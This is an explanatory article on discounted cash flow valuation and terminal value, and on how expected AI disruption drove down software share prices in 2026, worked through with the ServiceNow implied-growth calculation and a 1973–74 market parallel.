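# Why a stock's value depends on distant cash flows, and how expected AI disruption reprices technology shares

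## How a share is valued, and how much of the value lies far in the future

A share is part-ownership of a company. It gives its holder a claim on a portion of whatever cash the company pays out for as long as the company lasts. Analysts value that claim by forecasting the cash and converting each year's amount into its value today, a method known as discounted cash flow valuation. For most companies, the larger part of the total comes from years too distant to forecast in any detail. That part depends on a couple of broad assumptions about how fast the business will grow and whether competitors will reduce its profits.

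A new technology can upset those assumptions long before it affects a company's accounts. In the first four months of 2026, the software and services companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 17% of their market value because investors feared that artificial intelligence would let cheap competitors into the market. Yet forecasts of near-term earnings held up, according to GMT Eight's *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026). Such a fall might reflect panic or a sound calculation, and the calculation is simple enough to work through by hand.

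### The present-value sum

The cash that counts is free cash flow: what a business generates in a year after its running costs, taxes and investment. A dollar of it next year is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could put today's dollar to work elsewhere in the meantime, and because next year's dollar may not arrive. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors require for putting up with both. At r = 9%, a payment of $109 a year from now has a present value of $100. Adding up the present values of all future years gives the value of the business:

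V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + … = Σ CFₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

CFₜ is the free cash flow in year t. If it includes the cash available to both lenders and shareholders, the sum is enterprise value, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. If it includes only the cash left for shareholders, the sum is the value of the shares.

The sum has no last term, so nobody can use it without assuming some pattern for the later years. The simplest pattern is growth at a constant rate g for ever. Each term then equals the one before it times (1 + g)/(1 + r). Multiply the whole sum by that ratio and every term moves one place along, so that subtracting the new sum from the old one leaves only the first term:

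V − V(1 + g)/(1 + r) = CF₁/(1 + r)

Multiplying through by (1 + r) turns this into V(r − g) = CF₁, or

V = CF₁/(r − g)

This works only while g is below r. Otherwise the terms never shrink and the sum is infinite.

Gordon and Shapiro derived the formula in the 1950s, in *Capital Equipment Analysis*, to help executives decide how much to spend on new equipment. That decision required a discount rate, r. They knew the share price and the dividend, so they solved for r, which is the reverse of how the formula is usually used today. IBM's earnings in 1955 were only two or three percent of its share price, and no one believed that investors would accept so low a return from a common stock. Expected growth made up the difference. An investor who already has a view on r can instead solve for g, the growth rate implied by the market price.

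Long-run growth, g, has a ceiling well below r. A company that outgrew the economy for ever would end up larger than the economy, so in *Terminal Value* Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, caps g at the economy's growth rate. He uses the yield on government bonds to approximate that rate. The approximation is rough but reasonable, since ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.93% on average between 1954 and 2015, while the American economy grew 6.67% a year before adjusting for inflation.

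Few companies grow at one steady rate from today onward, so analysts forecast each of the first five or ten years separately and apply the constant-growth formula to the years after that. The value of the cash flows in those later years is called the terminal value. With a ten-year forecast, it equals CF₁₁/(r − g) as of year ten, and dividing by (1 + r)¹⁰ gives its value today.

In the constant-growth formula, r and g appear only as a difference. A one-point rise in r therefore lowers the value by the same amount as a one-point fall in g, and you can't tell from the price alone which one changed. Equity duration is the approximate percentage fall in a share's value for a one-point rise in the discount rate. Differentiating the formula with respect to r and dividing by V gives a duration of 1/(r − g), which is 16.7 when r is 9% and g is 3%. The actual loss from a one-point rise is a little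 smaller, 14.3%, because duration falls as the gap between r and g widens.

Farrell (1985), in *The Dividend Discount Model*, pointed out that a share's duration, 1/(r − g), is also one divided by its dividend yield, the yearly dividend as a fraction of the price. At the end of 1984 the S&P 500 yielded 4.5%, so its duration was 22 years, compared with eight for a twenty-year government bond. Growth shares pay low dividends relative to their price, so their durations are even longer. Leibowitz, Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Total Differential Approach to Equity Duration*, objected that durations of twenty years or more are calculated by keeping g fixed while r changes. Inflation that raises interest rates also tends to raise the prices companies charge, and the extra dividend growth offsets part of the fall in the share's value.

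### Two companies

Two hypothetical companies each have free cash flow of 100 next year and a discount rate of 9%. The first, Steady, increases its cash flow by 3% a year for ever, so its value is 100/(0.09 − 0.03), or 1,667. Cash flows from the first ten years account for 721 of that, and later cash flows account for 946, or about 57%. When growth is constant, the fraction of value beyond year n is ((1 + g)/(1 + r))ⁿ, where g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate. For Steady, this is (1.03/1.09)¹⁰.

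The cash flow of the second company, Fast, grows 20% a year through year ten and 3% a year afterwards. It reaches 516 in year ten. The terminal value at that date is 516 × 1.03/0.06, or about 8,860, which is worth about 3,740 today. The first ten years of cash flows add 1,470, so Fast is worth about 5,210. About 72% of that value comes from cash flows after year ten.

Suppose investors lower their forecast of growth after year ten from 3% to 2%. Neither company's accounts would show any difference for a decade, but Steady would lose about 9% of its value and Fast about 11%. The two falls are close because both companies have the same r and long-run g, so their terminal values drop by the same 15%. Terminal value makes up 57% of Steady's value and 72% of Fast's. A one-point rise in the discount rate would have a larger effect, lowering Steady's value by 14% and Fast's by 17%, because it reduces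 the present value of early cash flows as well as late ones.

The early years still matter because they set the base from which later cash flows grow. If Fast grows 15% a year through year ten instead of 20%, its value falls by 28%, and four-fifths of that loss is in the terminal value, even though growth after year ten is unchanged. Damodaran (2016) gives a similar example in *Terminal value ate my DCF*, in which growing ten percentage points faster each year for five years raises a company's terminal value from $1,380 million to $2,006 million, with the long-run growth rate fixed at 2%. He argues that the larger the terminal value's share of total value, the more attention an analyst should give to the years before it.

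### When growth is worth paying for

Steady and Fast got their growth free of charge, or at least the arithmetic kept the cost out of sight. Real companies have to spend money to grow. Let R be the return on new investment, meaning the extra yearly profit that each dollar of investment brings in. To grow at rate g, a company must reinvest a fraction g/R of its profit. With R at 18%, growth of 3% takes a sixth of profit. Shareholders and lenders get the rest, so

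V = profit × (1 − g/R)/(r − g)

where profit means next year's operating profit after tax. Bodmer, in *Using the Value Driver Formula to Access Value*, admits to an obsession with this equation, and it does repay some attention.

When the return on new investment, R, equals the discount rate, r, the term (1 − g/R) becomes (r − g)/r. The r − g then cancels, leaving V = profit/r, whatever the growth rate g. A company with profit of 100 and a discount rate of 9% is then worth 1,111 whether it grows at 5% or not at all. A dollar invested at 9% is worth exactly a dollar to investors who require 9%, so investing more at that return doesn't make them richer. If new investment returns 18%, growth of 3% raises the value to 1,389. If it returns only 6%, the same growth lowers the value to 833. Mauboussin and Callahan (2020), in *The Math of Value and Growth*, name acquisitions as the usual way for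 a company to grow while losing value.

Disruption can therefore reduce a company's value through its sales, its margins or its returns on investment, and the size of the loss depends on which of these it affects. The company worth 1,389 reinvests a sixth of its profit at 18%. If a price war permanently removes a tenth of its profit, its value also falls by a tenth. If new customers instead grow scarce, and the company finds only enough good projects to grow 2% a year, it invests less and pays out more. The higher payouts partly offset the slower growth, and its value falls 9%, to 1,270. If the company instead keeps reinvesting a sixth of its profit, but in products that rivals can now copy, and earns 12% on the money rather than 18%, growth also drops to 2%. It pays out no more of its profit than before, so its value falls 14%, to 1,190.

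The growth rate alone does not distinguish the last two cases. A sensitivity test that lowers g but leaves the early cash flows unchanged fits a company that must keep spending just to maintain its position. It overstates the loss in value for a company that can cut investment when opportunities dry up.

Valuation experts disagree about how long high returns last. Some purists hold that no company keeps a competitive advantage for ever, so the return on new investment in the terminal years should equal the discount rate and long-run growth should add nothing to the company's value. Damodaran accepts the logic but says that in practice high returns seem to long outlast high growth. Mauboussin and Callahan lean towards the purists. They use an example from Bruce Greenwald, a professor at Columbia Business School, about an imaginary company called Top Toaster. Competitors gradually copy its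 product until new investment earns no more than investors require, and Greenwald concludes that "in the long run, everything is a toaster." Much of the argument over AI and software is about how soon competition will reduce returns to that level.

Investors may also come to expect a company to shrink, not just stop growing. The formula can be used for this case too, although analysts rarely do so. Damodaran gives the example of a company with profit of $100 million and a discount rate of 10% that shrinks by 5% a year forever. It is worth $667 million. If it can also sell assets as it shrinks, and those assets were earning only 7.5%, it is worth about $1,111 million. That is more than the $1,000 million it would be worth if it stayed the same size, because the assets it sells earn less than the 10% investors require. Not every declining company is able to do this. According to a CFA Institute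 article, BlackBerry, the maker of phones with keyboards, reached a market value of $80 billion in 2008, the year after Apple introduced the iPhone, and lost 96% of it within four years.

A company can lose a lot of value after a small profit miss, even if it is still growing. Mauboussin and Callahan model a company whose profit grows 10% a year for fifteen years, with a 20% return on new investment and a 6.7% discount rate. If they lower the growth rate to 7%, next year's profit is 107 instead of 110, a miss of less than 3%. But the price-earnings multiple (share price divided by profit per share) that the cash flows can support falls from 32.3 to 24.9, or 23%. The larger drop is justified if the slower growth lasts, although investors who compare the two percentages often think the market has overreacted.

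### Goldman Sachs's estimates of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published estimates of how much the US stock market's value depends on distant profits. *AI disruption puts focus on long-term value of US equities*, a Reuters article by Siddarth S, reports the main results. Goldman estimated that terminal value, here the value of profits expected beyond the next ten years, made up about 75% of the S&P 500's equity value, close to a 25-year high. It compared this level to earlier periods of optimism about long-term growth, including the dotcom boom. It also estimated that a one-percentage-point drop in long-run growth would cut the companies' combined enterprise value by about 15%.

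The method was an adjusted ten-year dividend discount model, which adds the present value of ten years of forecast payments to shareholders to the present value of a terminal value. GMT Eight gives the breakdown by type of company as a share of enterprise value, so its figure for the whole index is 72% rather than 75%.

| Companies | Share of enterprise value beyond year ten | Fall in enterprise value from one point less long-run growth |
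|---|---|---|
| High-growth | 84% | 29% |
| S&P 500 | 72% | 15% |
| Low-growth | 59% | 10% |

These figures come from a model, and a different discount rate would change them. Traders do, however, price near-term dividends directly through dividend futures, which pay out according to an index's dividends in a given year. CME Group found that in late January 2024 the contracts covering roughly the next ten years added up to 641 index points, while the S&P 500 stood at 4,905. A decade of dividends therefore came to 13% of the index's price, even before discounting. At the start of 2017, the contracts added up to 497 points and the index stood at 2,270, which made the proportion 22%.

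The contracts exclude share buybacks, through which American companies also return a lot of cash, so the 13% understates what shareholders can expect within ten years and does not contradict Goldman's 25%. The drift since 2017 does match the direction Goldman describes. Interactive Brokers' *The growing divide between equity indices and dividend futures* reports that the index has risen 275% since 2016, while the priced dividends of the following decade have risen 76%, and looks to the index's changing mix of industries for an explanation.

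Goldman also examined why some companies' shares are more expensive than others', as measured by the forward multiple, which is the share price divided by the profits per share expected over the next twelve months. Companies with implied long-term growth one standard deviation higher had forward multiples about four points higher. That was roughly three times the effect of recent earnings growth, of company size or of a strong balance sheet. If Goldman calculates implied growth from share prices, as the name suggests, some of this link is built in, because a high share price will imply high growth whatever the reason for the price.

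Near-term expectations matter more for changes in multiples over time. Since 1990, they have explained about three times as much of the quarterly movement in multiples as long-term expectations have, because forecasts of long-term growth usually change slowly. Expected long-run growth therefore mostly explains which shares are expensive, and has little to do with why they move in an ordinary quarter. Investors rarely cut their long-run growth forecasts within a few weeks. When they do, they have little information to go on, because only 5% of S&P 500 companies discussed any financial measure more than five years ahead in their recent earnings calls, and those were mainly utilities and property companies.

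### Why the gap matters more than the share

The 75% figure depends on where the analyst stops forecasting, so it is not a warning in itself. Steady, which grows at 3%, has 75% of its value beyond year five, 57% beyond year ten and 32% beyond year twenty. The company is worth 1,667 in every case.

Damodaran calculates that the same 75% of value lies beyond the forecast for a firm with no period of fast growth, if the forecast ends after five years. For companies that burn cash while they build, the proportion can pass 100%, and it reaches 170% in his most extreme case. He does not find these figures alarming. Between 1928 and 2015, rising prices supplied about two-thirds of the yearly return on American shares and dividends about a third, so a valuation that puts most of the value in the eventual price is consistent with how investors have made their money.

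A large terminal share need not reflect optimism about growth. Mauboussin and Callahan (2021), in *Market-Expected Return on Investment*, value a company with profit of 100, growing 8% a year for ten years, at a discount rate of 7%. They assume growth adds no value after year ten, so they calculate terminal value by dividing year eleven's profit by 0.07. The company is worth 2,231, of which 70% is terminal value. They also divide the total using a method from the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani. Today's profit, continued forever without growth, accounts for 1,429, or 64%, and new investment that earns more than the discount rate accounts for the other 36%. Much of the value in the far future therefore depends on the present business continuing, which a rival technology may prevent.

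The objection shows that a stock is not necessarily overpriced because terminal value makes up a high proportion of its value. It is a weaker objection to Goldman's historical comparison, which presumably uses the same ten-year cut-off throughout. But a fall in the discount rate would also raise the proportion, so the comparison with the dotcom years does not measure only optimism about growth.

The gap between r and g is a better guide to how far a price could fall. The table below adds two companies to Steady and Fast. All four have free cash flow of 100 next year and a discount rate of 9%. The last column shows the loss in value if growth after year ten is one percentage point lower.

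| Growth path | r − g after year ten | Value | Share beyond year ten | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 3% for ever | 6 points | 1,667 | 57% | 9% |
| Fast: 20% through year ten, then 3% | 6 points | 5,210 | 72% | 11% |
| 5% for ever | 4 points | 2,500 | 69% | 14% |
| 7% for ever | 2 points | 5,000 | 83% | 28% |

Fast and the company in the bottom row both sell for about fifty times next year's cash, yet the one-point cut lowers the bottom-row company's value by more than twice as much. Fast's high price comes mainly from ten years of rapid growth, while the other company's comes from a narrow gap between its discount rate and its growth rate. One extra point widens a two-point gap by half but a six-point gap by only a sixth. Growth of 7% for ever would exceed Damodaran's ceiling in most economies, but a discount rate of 6% and growth of 4% would also give a two-point gap.

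Goldman's figures show the same thing. Dividing each fall in enterprise value by the share of value beyond year ten gives a fall in terminal value of about 35% for high-growth companies, 21% for the index and 17% for low-growth companies. If the cut in growth takes effect only after year ten, those falls correspond to gaps of roughly two, four and five points between the discount rate and the growth rate. High-growth companies lose nearly three times as much of their enterprise value as low-growth companies. Their terminal share is 1.4 times as large, and their narrower gap accounts for the remaining factor of two.

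Nobody can observe the gap. It is a small difference between two estimates, so an error of half a point in either one matters. Gordon and Shapiro took some comfort from discounting, which makes an error about any single distant year almost harmless. Steady's entire cash flow in year thirty, for example, makes up about 1% of its value. But an error in g affects every distant year, and it compounds.

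Barsky and De Long (1993), in *Why Does the Stock Market Fluctuate?*, found that the long swings in American share prices across a century were broadly consistent with investors estimating the long-run growth rate of dividends from past dividends and revising the estimate over time. In their model, changes in the underlying growth rate can be too small to detect in the dividend record and still move prices a great deal.

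## ServiceNow, February 2026: what growth a share price assumes

Instead of forecasting a company's distant growth, investors can calculate the growth its share price implies. The result still depends on the discount rate and on forecasts for the next few years. In February 2026 Breakingviews, the financial commentary arm of Reuters, calculated implied growth for 76 companies in industries where shares had fallen on fears of AI. Its worked example was ServiceNow, an American company whose software helps large enterprises run their IT and human resources departments.

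On 28 January, ServiceNow reported quarterly subscription revenue of $3.47 billion, up 21% from a year earlier, and forecast growth of 20% to 21% for 2026, above the roughly 18% analysts had expected. Yet its shares had already lost 40% in a year, according to Kahn (2026), in *ServiceNow stock falls despite earnings beat*, and they slipped another 4% that evening. They then fell further in the wider sell-off in software shares.

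### From a price to a growth rate

GMT8 Press' *Under the impact of AI, is the software industry moving towards "zombification"?* reproduces the Breakingviews calculation. ServiceNow's enterprise value was $105 billion, and analysts expected its free cash flow to rise from $5.8 billion in 2026 to $10.3 billion in 2029. The table assumes steady growth of 21% a year to fill in 2027 and 2028, and applies Breakingviews' 10% discount rate.

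| Year | Free cash flow ($bn) | Divided by | Value today ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.8 | 1.000 | 5.8 |
| 2027 | 7.0 | 1.100 | 6.4 |
| 2028 | 8.5 | 1.210 | 7.0 |
| 2029 | 10.3 | 1.331 | 7.7 |

Cash from the four years comes to about $27 billion. Buyers at $105 billion were therefore paying the other $78 billion, or 74% of the price, for cash that would arrive from 2030 onward. An investor who requires a 10% annual return needs that later cash to be worth $114 billion (78 × 1.1⁴) after four years.

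The last step finds the growth rate that makes the terminal value equal $114 billion. If T is the terminal value and CF is the cash flow of 2029, the constant-growth formula is T = CF(1 + g)/(r − g). Rearranging it gives

g = (rT − CF)/(T + CF) = (11.4 − 10.3)/(114 + 10.3) = 0.9%

The top of that fraction is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest changes to the inputs, including the dates of the cash flows, change the answer a lot. Breakingviews treats the 2026 cash as already in hand when it calculates the $27 billion, but its four years of compounding suit cash that arrives at the end of each year. Using year-end dates throughout gives 1.2%, and start-of-year dates give 0.1%. The calculations below keep Breakingviews' dating to match its figures.

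A year earlier, ServiceNow's enterprise value was around $200 billion. The same calculation at that price gives implied growth of 5.7%. Because it keeps the 2026 forecasts and changes only the price, this figure is a benchmark, not a record of what investors believed in early 2025. It is also a high rate for any company to sustain for ever, not far below the long-run growth rate of the whole American economy. Buyers at $200 billion more likely expected rapid growth to last beyond 2029. Growth of 15.5% a year from 2030 to 2034, followed by 3% for ever, supports the same price.

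A similar caution applies to the 0.9% figure. Businesses don't usually go from 21% growth to almost none from one year to the next. Suppose ServiceNow's cash flow grew 15% in 2030, 10% in 2031 and 5% in 2032. After that, it would have to shrink by 2.2% a year forever to be worth only $105 billion. The 0.9% averages over whatever path investors had in mind, so when the price suggests they expect stagnation, they may expect several more good years followed by a long decline.

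### Adding the chance of disruption

Investors who feared AI were probably not thinking about a perpetual growth rate at all. They were thinking that customers might leave. Let h be the fraction of the remaining cash flow that they expect disruption to take away each year, and let g be the growth rate the business would have had without it. Each year's expected cash flow is then the previous year's multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − h), so the growth rate that belongs in the formula is

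(1 + g)(1 − h) − 1

With g at 5.7%, this equals 0.9% when 1 − h = 1.009/1.057, so h is about 4.5%. If investors expect ServiceNow to lose 4.5% of its remaining cash flow every year from 2030, that is enough to lower its value from $200 billion to $105 billion.

The same h can describe two different futures. Rivals may take 4.5% of the remaining business every year, or the business may carry on untouched but face a 4.5% chance each year that a rival destroys it. In the second case, the probability of surviving twenty years is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. Expected cash flows are the same in both cases, so a shareholder who is indifferent to risk would pay the same price for either.

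The size of the implied loss depends on the growth rate assumed without disruption. If that rate is 3% instead of 5.7%, a yearly loss of 2% is enough to explain the price, and the chance of surviving twenty years rises to about 66%. The timing is also uncertain, because a single 55% drop in ServiceNow's cash flow in 2030, followed by 5.7% growth, would produce the same terminal value of $114 billion.

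### Other explanations of the same price

The fall from $200 billion to $105 billion might have nothing to do with cash flows after 2029. Breakingviews holds the first four years of cash flows and the discount rate fixed, so its method has to attribute the whole $95 billion to lower expected long-run growth. Each row below changes something other than long-run growth.

| | Free cash flow in 2029 ($bn) | Growth after 2029 | Discount rate | Enterprise value ($bn) |
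|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10.3 | 5.7% | 10% | 200 |
| Slower growth, or a 4.5% yearly loss | 10.3 | 0.9% | 10% | 105 |
| Higher required return | 10.3 | 5.7% | 13.9% | 105 |
| Lower cash flow before 2030 | 5.1 | 5.7% | 10% | 105 |
| Lower cash flow and ordinary growth | 8.1 | 3.0% | 10% | 105 |

If investors still expected everything in the benchmark but now required a return of 13.9%, they would pay $105 billion. Higher interest rates alone are a poor explanation for such a large increase, almost four points, because they would also have lowered the prices of other shares with distant cash flows. Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, found that software had fallen well below both the broader technology index and the whole market. Investors may still have come to see software in particular as riskier and required a higher return to hold it.

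That explanation is hard to separate from fear of disruption, because analysts often allow for possible failure by raising the discount rate. In *Valuation of Cash Flows with Time-Varying Cessation Risk*, Saha and Malkiel (2012) derive the discount rate that accounts for a changing probability that cash flows stop. With a constant probability h, the adjusted rate is (1 + r)/(1 − h) − 1. An investor who requires 10% and sees a 3.4% chance each year, starting in 2027, that ServiceNow's cash flows will stop for good should discount the forecasts at 13.9%. A second investor who sees no danger of failure but dislikes the stock's volatility might also discount them at 13.9% and reach the same price.

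The remaining possible explanation is lower cash flows before 2030. If growth in later years stays at 5.7%, cash flow would have to fall gradually to $5.1 billion by 2029, half of what analysts forecast. The scenario in the last row of the table is easier to believe. If cash flow is about a fifth below the forecast in 2029 and then grows at an ordinary 3% a year, the company is worth $105 billion without any long stagnation.

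Some analysts expected disappointing results in the near term. In April 2026, students at the University of Iowa argued that ServiceNow's margins would shrink as the market for workflow automation matured, because customers would consolidate their suppliers and the company would have to spend more on sales to keep growing. The company forecast the opposite, but only for 2026. Chessum reported that most firms in the sector had met or beaten revenue and earnings forecasts while their shares fell by 20% to 40%. Those results make an immediate collapse in cash flow unlikely, but they would not yet show a weaker 2028 or 2029.

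### What could separate the explanations

Customer retention is probably the most useful evidence. Clouded Judgement (2026), a newsletter on software companies, identified two assumptions behind these valuations that investors had begun to doubt: that customers would keep renewing at high and stable rates, and that there would be any terminal value at all. Investors can check only the first within a year or two. If renewals weaken, cash flows before 2030 are at risk and a yearly loss after 2030 becomes more believable. If renewals hold while the share price stays low, investors either expect the damage later or require a higher return.

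However, retention can mislead because large customers sign contracts for several years. A company may keep their revenue for some time after they have decided its product is no longer worth buying. Renewal prices and the number of paid users per customer should fall before retention does.

Loan prices help distinguish a fear of slow growth from a fear of early failure. A lender who is repaid gains nothing from fast growth and loses nothing from slow growth, so a fear of stagnation should hurt shares much more than loans, while a fear of early failure should hurt both. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg index, reported that more than $17.7 billion of American technology companies' loans fell to distressed prices in the four weeks before 5 February. Lenders evidently doubted that some borrowers would survive long enough to repay. ServiceNow was not among those borrowers, and companies owned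 by private equity typically carry far more debt, so a modest loss of revenue can endanger them.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes another test, an event study, which compares share returns around a piece of news with the returns normally expected. Here the news is AI developers' announcements of new abilities, such as Anthropic's material on AI agents that modernise old programs written in COBOL, a business language from 1959. Investors who believe the announcement should mark down firms that are paid to do this work by hand and perhaps mark up firms that buy it. A general rise in the discount rate would not separate sellers from buyers in this way. But an event study can't show whether investors cut their forecasts for a company or started demanding a higher return from it, since both could follow from the same announcement.

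ServiceNow's cash flows from 2027 to 2029 will help test whether the share price reflected lower near-term cash. If cash flow reaches $10.3 billion in 2029, that explanation was wrong. The growth rate after 2029 will take much longer to observe.

### The other 75 companies

ServiceNow was typical of the 76 companies, whose median implied growth rate was also 0.9%. The group included members of the BVP Nasdaq Emerging Cloud Index, which tracks companies that sell software over the internet, and some European software firms and struggling providers of data and professional services. About 60% had share prices consistent with some growth from 2030, but only a third had implied growth above 2%, roughly the rate of inflation. Investors were therefore valuing about two-thirds of these businesses as if they would shrink or fail to grow after inflation.

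At a 10% discount rate, a business that never grows is worth ten times its yearly cash flow. ServiceNow's implied terminal value of $114 billion was about eleven times its 2029 cash flow, which implied only slight growth after that year. If its enterprise value had fallen about another 7%, to $97 billion, the implied growth would have been zero.

The share prices of Monday.com, RingCentral and Wix.com implied that free cash flow would be much lower from 2030 onward. Monday.com, which makes project management software, had a market value of about $4 billion after its shares fell 22% on 9 February, according to Wolf Street's *Software Company monday.com Plunges 22% today* (2026). It also had $1.62 billion in cash and securities. Subtracting those leaves about $2.4 billion for the business itself, before adding any debt. That is twice its 2025 revenue of $1.2 billion, which was still growing,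 though more slowly than before.

Breakingviews concluded that investors expected AI to "zombify" most of these companies rather than quickly eliminate them. The calculation is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, because under the loss formula a 4.5% yearly chance that the company is destroyed produces the same price as a gradual slowdown into stagnation.

A share price that seems to assume stagnation can also reflect two very different possible outcomes. If ServiceNow has a one-in-three chance of growing 5% a year for ever after 2029 and a two-in-three chance of shrinking 5% a year, its terminal value is $216 billion in the good case and $65 billion in the bad one, for a weighted average of about $116 billion. That corresponds to implied growth of 1.0%, even though the weighted average of the two growth rates is −1.7%. Implied growth is higher than the growth investors expect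 on average because value rises faster and faster as g approaches r, which gives the good case a disproportionate effect on the average value.

### Weak points in the method

Breakingviews called its own analysis very rough. Its main worry was that brokers' analysts might not have lowered their forecasts for the years to 2029, while investors were already using gloomier ones. In mid-February, Paperjam (2026) quoted one market commentator who was seeing cuts to forecasts of 2026 earnings and expected the cuts to accelerate. If ServiceNow's cash flow grows steadily to a 2029 level 10% below forecast, the implied growth rate rises from 0.9% to 1.9%, because buyers paying the same price for less cash before 2030 must be counting on more afterwards.

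Using one discount rate for all 76 companies also distorts the comparison between them. For ServiceNow, moving the rate one percentage point either side of 10% changes implied growth from −0.4% a year (at 9%) to 2.2% (at 11%), or from a slight decline to growth roughly in line with inflation. A small, risky software firm should have a higher rate than an established data publisher such as RELX, whose shares had fallen by about a third since the end of 2025. Using 10% for both makes investors look too pessimistic about the risky firm and too optimistic about the safe one. Giving each company its own rate could change the ranking even if the median stayed about the same.

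The treatment of pay in shares matters at least as much. Software companies give employees a good part of their pay as new shares. This uses no cash, so the free cash flow that companies usually report is higher than if they paid the same amount in money. Existing shareholders still bear the cost, because they then own a smaller part of the company. The forecast of $5.8 billion for 2026 appears to use this usual measure, without subtracting share-based pay, since it equals about 37% of the subscription revenue that ServiceNow expected, close to the company's reported free-cash-flow margin of 35%. If share-based pay came to a fifth of free cash flow, subtracting it would raise implied growth from 0.9%, which is close to stagnation, to about 3.0%, a fairly ordinary long-run rate.

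Acquisitions raise the same difficulty. The usual measure of free cash flow deducts spending on equipment but not the cost of buying other companies, even when the forecasts include the growth those companies bring. ServiceNow had agreed to pay $7.75 billion for Armis, a cybersecurity company, and $2.85 billion for Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for employees. Together these cost nearly twice its forecast free cash flow for 2026. The Iowa students thought such deals were lowering the company's return on capital. Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, told Kahn that the company could grow more than 20% a year without them and that he bought firms for their technology and staff. If the students are closer to the truth, shareholders will have paid separately for some of the growth in the $10.3 billion forecast for 2029.

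Correcting for stale forecasts, share-based pay and acquisitions would in each case raise implied growth, while the main change that would reduce it is a lower discount rate. The 0.9% figure therefore probably overstates investors' pessimism about the years after 2029, unless 10% was too high a required return for ServiceNow. The comparison with 5.7% is more reliable because most of these errors affect both figures. For instance, subtracting a fifth of cash flow for share-based pay also raises the benchmark, from 5.7% to about 6.6%, so the drop in implied growth is still large.

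### Jefferies's liquidation value

The investment bank Jefferies estimated what software companies would be worth if their managers accepted decline and ran them for cash. The managers would cut spending on sales, marketing and research, let some customers go, and earn an operating profit margin of 70% on those who stayed. Jefferies says that software companies under private-equity ownership have reached such margins. It calls the resulting valuation "liquidation value", although no assets would be sold off. GMT8 Press reports that several companies were trading close to this value, including SAP, the German business-software group, whose market value was $260 billion.

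A shrinking business can be worth as much as a growing one if it keeps more of its revenue. Suppose a made-up company has revenue of 100 next year, turns 30 of that into free cash flow, and grows 0.9% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth 30/(0.10 − 0.009), or about 330. If its managers cut costs until 70 of every 100 in revenue becomes free cash flow, the company is still worth about 330 even if its revenue falls by 11% every year forever, ignoring tax and the cost of the cuts. After ten years of that decline, it would have less than a third of its revenue left.

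If the revenue falls by 20% a year instead, the company is worth only 233. Its value depends on how quickly customers leave once the product stops improving. Private equity's past results may be a poor guide, because running a company for cash works best when customers find it hard to switch, and investors feared AI would make switching easier. No major software or data company had adopted the strategy by the time of the Breakingviews article, and ServiceNow had little reason to while its revenue was still growing at about 20%.

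If SAP really could be worth its market value while being run for cash, its low share price meant that buyers were paying almost nothing for its chance of succeeding in AI.

### Valuing decisions that managers have yet to make

Jefferies's calculation depends on managers being able to keep investing while AI products look promising and switch to running the company for cash if those products fail. A discounted cash flow forecast with a single path for the future can't account for that choice. Real-options valuation can, because it treats a business decision as something like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to act later.

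Suppose a company can spend 10 on a trial of a new AI product, with a 40% chance of success. It can then spend another 50 to launch the product, which will be worth 120 if the trial succeeded and 20 if it failed. Ignoring discounting, a forecast that assumes a launch in every case gives an average product value of 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 20 = 60. That equals the total cost, so the project is worth nothing. But sensible managers would launch only after a successful trial, so the project is worth 0.4 × (120 − 50) − 10 = 18, all of which comes from the option to stop after a failed trial.

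*Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that adopt or sell AI, and finds three faults in the standard method. The method reduces a series of conditional decisions to one growth rate. It uses a single discount rate, even though risk should fall as a company passes each technical or regulatory hurdle. And it assigns no value to the option to delay, expand or abandon a project. Two analysts who disagree about such a company may be unable to tell where they disagree, because each has put all their opinions into a single number.

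Their alternative keeps the ordinary valuation and adds a separate amount for AI:

V = V_DCF + V_AI

The second term, V_AI, comes from a sequence of milestones, such as redesigning a process, putting a company's own model to work or getting a regulator's approval. A panel of experts estimates each milestone's probability of success by comparing success factors two at a time. The analyst then splits the milestone's value into five components: the baseline value, the improvement in operations, the value of later options that success opens up, the cost of regulation and the cost of carrying out the work. Companies that only use off-the-shelf chatbots get no V_AI, since any competitor can buy the same tools.

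Splitting value this way also changes the ServiceNow result. McDermott argued to investors that AI agents would need a central system to reach a company's data and tools, and that ServiceNow would provide it. If buyers thought the chance of this was worth $10 billion, they were paying only $95 billion for the existing business, and its implied growth was −0.3% instead of 0.9%. Investors could have been more pessimistic about the existing business than the 0.9% figure suggests, and hopeful about a new one.

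However, an analyst cannot tell from the price how to divide the $105 billion. A model with a probability and five components for every milestone can reach $105 billion in many more ways than a model with one growth rate. The advantage of the milestone model is that each assumption concerns a particular event, so an analyst can later check whether the event happened. Kurz and colleagues have tried the method on one company, which sells AI-based software to the energy industry. They found that most of the risk lay in the later options, which depend on earlier successes. They present the case as a demonstration that the method is coherent, and leave it to future work to test whether its valuations are closer than ordinary ones to the prices companies eventually sell for.

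## The fall of established American companies in 1973–74

Nobody can yet check investors' beliefs about ServiceNow's cash flows after 2029, but we have half a century of results with which to judge the fall in American share prices in 1973 and 1974. Between December 1972 and December 1974, the price-earnings multiple of the S&P 500 dropped from 19.5 to 7.5. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of American shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, and stayed at that proportion for the next ten years.

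The fall is usually attributed to the oil crisis, inflation and recession. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argued instead that share prices fell because investors realised that the old technologies were losing momentum or would give way to information technology (IT), while the firms that would profit from IT did not add to the market's value until the 1980s. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, modelled and tested this idea. In their account, computers were going to make the economy richer, but most of the shares on sale in 1973 were claims on the companies that computers would displace.

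### How good news can lower share prices

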